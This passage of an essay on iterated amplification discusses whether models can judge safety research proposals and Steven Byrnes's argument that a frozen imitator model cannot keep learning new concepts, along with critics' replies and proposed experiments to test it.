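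A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that Fable 5 had used little reasoning and no web search. Both the people and the model might do better with more effort. Amplification could add some on the model's side, for example by having copies of it investigate each proposal's assumptions before it chooses. Even a perfect score would only show that a model can predict what experts prefer, and experts may be wrong about which projects will succeed.

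The agents that fixed measured failures didn't need good research judgement, because they could try a method, see its score and try another. Starting from a human researcher's idea didn't improve their results. People choosing between safety proposals have no such score, and the methods that compete with amplification don't have one either, so a better way of judging research would be very valuable. Baig and colleagues built their test because automating safety research will require the ability to judge it. But amplification relies on models to help people judge research, and so far the models aren't good at this.

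### Can a frozen model keep learning?

Steven Byrnes expects amplification to fall behind for a more basic reason. In March 2026, he argued that a model trained to imitate people can't reproduce the way they keep learning. Over a 20-year career, a person forms new concepts and builds others on them, and their brain changes as they do, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works. In Byrnes's view, the model may imitate a person well as they are today, but it can't imitate how they would develop over the following years.

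One of Byrnes's examples is a program learning to play the video game Breakout. It starts at random and improves by adjusting its parameters over a million steps. Suppose a second network learns to predict the program's moves, and its developers then freeze its parameters. To keep improving as the program would, the frozen network would have to work out, in its temporary calculations, what millions of further adjustments would do. An imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by finding the program's learning method and running it, but Byrnes thinks a real network couldn't.

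If Byrnes is right, a team of imitators could combine existing ideas but would stall when a problem needed deep new ones. He thinks a group of human geniuses sealed off from the world for 100 years would develop new sciences and schools of philosophy, but he doubts that a group of language models would.

Each distillation step in amplification changes the model's parameters, but the model learns only from answers that the person and the copies have already produced. If none of them can develop a new concept while working, there is no new concept to distil. Byrnes also doubts that language models on their own could come up with useful new concepts and train them into their parameters. When a commenter suggested a recent mathematical system as a counterexample, he replied that it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such programs existed.

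A person who stays involved can keep learning and pass new ideas on to the copies. But amplification would then need people to supply the deepest ideas, and it could fall behind any system that had learned to develop such ideas itself.

Critics reply that notes and long contexts could replace changes to a model's parameters. Much of the dispute is about a thought experiment in which developers remove everything about linear algebra from a model's training data, then give the trained model textbooks on the subject. Byrnes predicts that it couldn't solve tricky problems that go beyond the books. The concepts build on one another, so eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrices. The model has only a fixed number of layers to work through all this before it writes each word, and what it works out isn't stored in its parameters.

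One critic answers that the model can write down each idea as it works it out, in terms it can easily absorb later, and that reinforcement learning could train it to write better notes. The critic adds that AI research may not require new concepts as deep as those of linear algebra, because models have already learned most of the relevant fields. Byrnes responds that notes are just more textbook pages, which the model must still make sense of from scratch.

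The critic seems right that writing extends what a model can work out, since models solve harder problems when they reason in steps. But reasoning through one problem is different from gaining a concept that makes later problems easier, and the critic agrees that current models are bad at gaining such concepts.

The linear algebra experiment would be the most direct test. If a frozen model solved problems well beyond the textbooks, and solved them more easily as its notes accumulated, Byrnes would be wrong about notes. In the Breakout example, researchers could stop recording while the program was still a mediocre player, then see whether the imitator found better strategies than any in the recordings. A commenter cited a published experiment in which an imitator seemed to do this, but later conceded that its graph didn't establish it. The imitator had probably learned from later and better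 play than the graph showed.

To test amplification itself, researchers could withhold a field from a model's training and then run several rounds of amplification. In each round, a person and copies of the model would study the field's textbooks, write notes and answer one another's questions, and the next model would train on the results. Examiners would use an answer key only to measure progress. If each new model understood the field better and could extend it, amplification could learn new concepts without an external objective. If progress stopped at what the textbooks contained, while a separate model trained on the answer key kept improving, the difference in their scores would measure how far amplification fell short of Christiano's requirement.
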